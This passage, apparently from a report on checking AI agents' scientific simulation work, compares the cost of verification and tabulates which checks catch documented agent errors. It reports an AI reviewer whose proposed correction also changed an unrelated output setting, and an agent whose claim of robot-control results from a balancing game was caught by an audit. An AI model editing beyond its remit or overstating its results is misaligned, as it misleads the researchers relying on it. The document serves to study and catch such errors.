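A reviewer that looks for faults may find too many, as the one Taverniers and colleagues tested did. It also proposed corrections to the 12 faulty inputs. Seven of these corrections passed the existing checks, but one of the seven also changed an unrelated output setting. Letting a reviewer report a contradiction is therefore safer than letting it edit the file.

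### What the checks cost

Reading values back costs very little once someone has written the list. The cost of altered or repeated runs depends on the task:

- The carbon storage system typically took 2.4 minutes to go from the request to a checked result for the injection problem, so a user could easily run several variations.
- An attempt in *RECLAIM* cost $12.21 on average, most of it for computing time, and each confirmed reproduction cost $66.
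- Astra and Fable together cost about $0.77 per finite element task. Claude Opus 5, working alone with similar software, cost about $0.45.

An expert's time can easily cost more than any of these. The dark matter agent typically costs $1.48 per paper, but Yuan and Ramanathan haven't measured how long an expert needs to review its output. To make the review faster, their system draws the proposed limit in red over all the existing limits in grey. An expert would notice a curve that was 10,000 times too high, but would probably miss one that the software had made 18% too low by rescaling it twice.

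Someone with little time could start by checking the conditions that differ from the usual ones, because falling back on a default does no harm when the requested value is the same.

### Conditions that nobody listed

A list protects only the conditions on it. To find the others, a user can trace each value in the finished input file back to its source. The software that Waks and Glocker describe helps by marking each entry in a study as explicit, inferred or missing, so the user can check the inferred and missing entries first.

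This is hard to do thoroughly. GEOS has thousands of possible settings, and nobody would review them all for every simulation. A more practical check would cover values left over from an example file, values that differ between repeated runs, and defaults that strongly affect the result. Even then, a default may not appear in the file, as with the compressible fluid in the oil reservoir simulation.

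### Which check would catch which error

The table below shows whether four kinds of check catch the errors from the earlier cases. "Caught" and "missed" describe what happened in a documented case. "Yes" and "no" are inferences about whether the check would catch the error.

| Error | Balance or consistency within the result | Setup compared with the request | One value changed | Known limit or outside value |
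|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ends on the beam | No | Yes | Yes, if the supports change | Yes, zero moment at the ends |
| Hard scale left out of the uncertainty band | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jet function copied from another system | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Reactor inlet velocity four times too high | Missed | Yes, after converting the flow rate | No | Yes, by hand calculation |
| Transport equation without the density | Unreliable | No | No | Yes, with the reaction off |
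| CO₂ injected too fast and without a stop | Missed | Yes | Only if the agent ignores the requested rate | Yes, from the requested total |
| Caprock as permeable as the storage layer | Missed | Yes, layer by layer | No | No |
| Square root taken twice | No | Yes | Yes | Caught by a range check |
| Wrong number of washes | No | Caught by a second model | Only if the agent ignores the requested number | Perhaps, in wells without a sample |
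| Robot control claimed from a balancing game | No | Caught by an audit | No | Yes |
| Injection count added to the eye model | No | Caught by reading the code | Yes, if someone removes the count | Clear difference in four of eight runs |
| Current law applied to an old case | No | Yes, if the list includes the date | Yes, if the date changes | Yes, where the two versions differ |
| Search cut off at 1,000 records | No | No | Yes, if a broader search still returns 1,000 | Yes, from the total number of matches |

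Comparing the setup with the request would not catch three of these errors. The researcher had not specified a transport equation and Schwartz had not specified a jet function, so neither request contained anything to check those choices against. In the database search, the agent sent the right query and the limit applied only to the results, so the user would have to compare the number of records returned with the number that matched.
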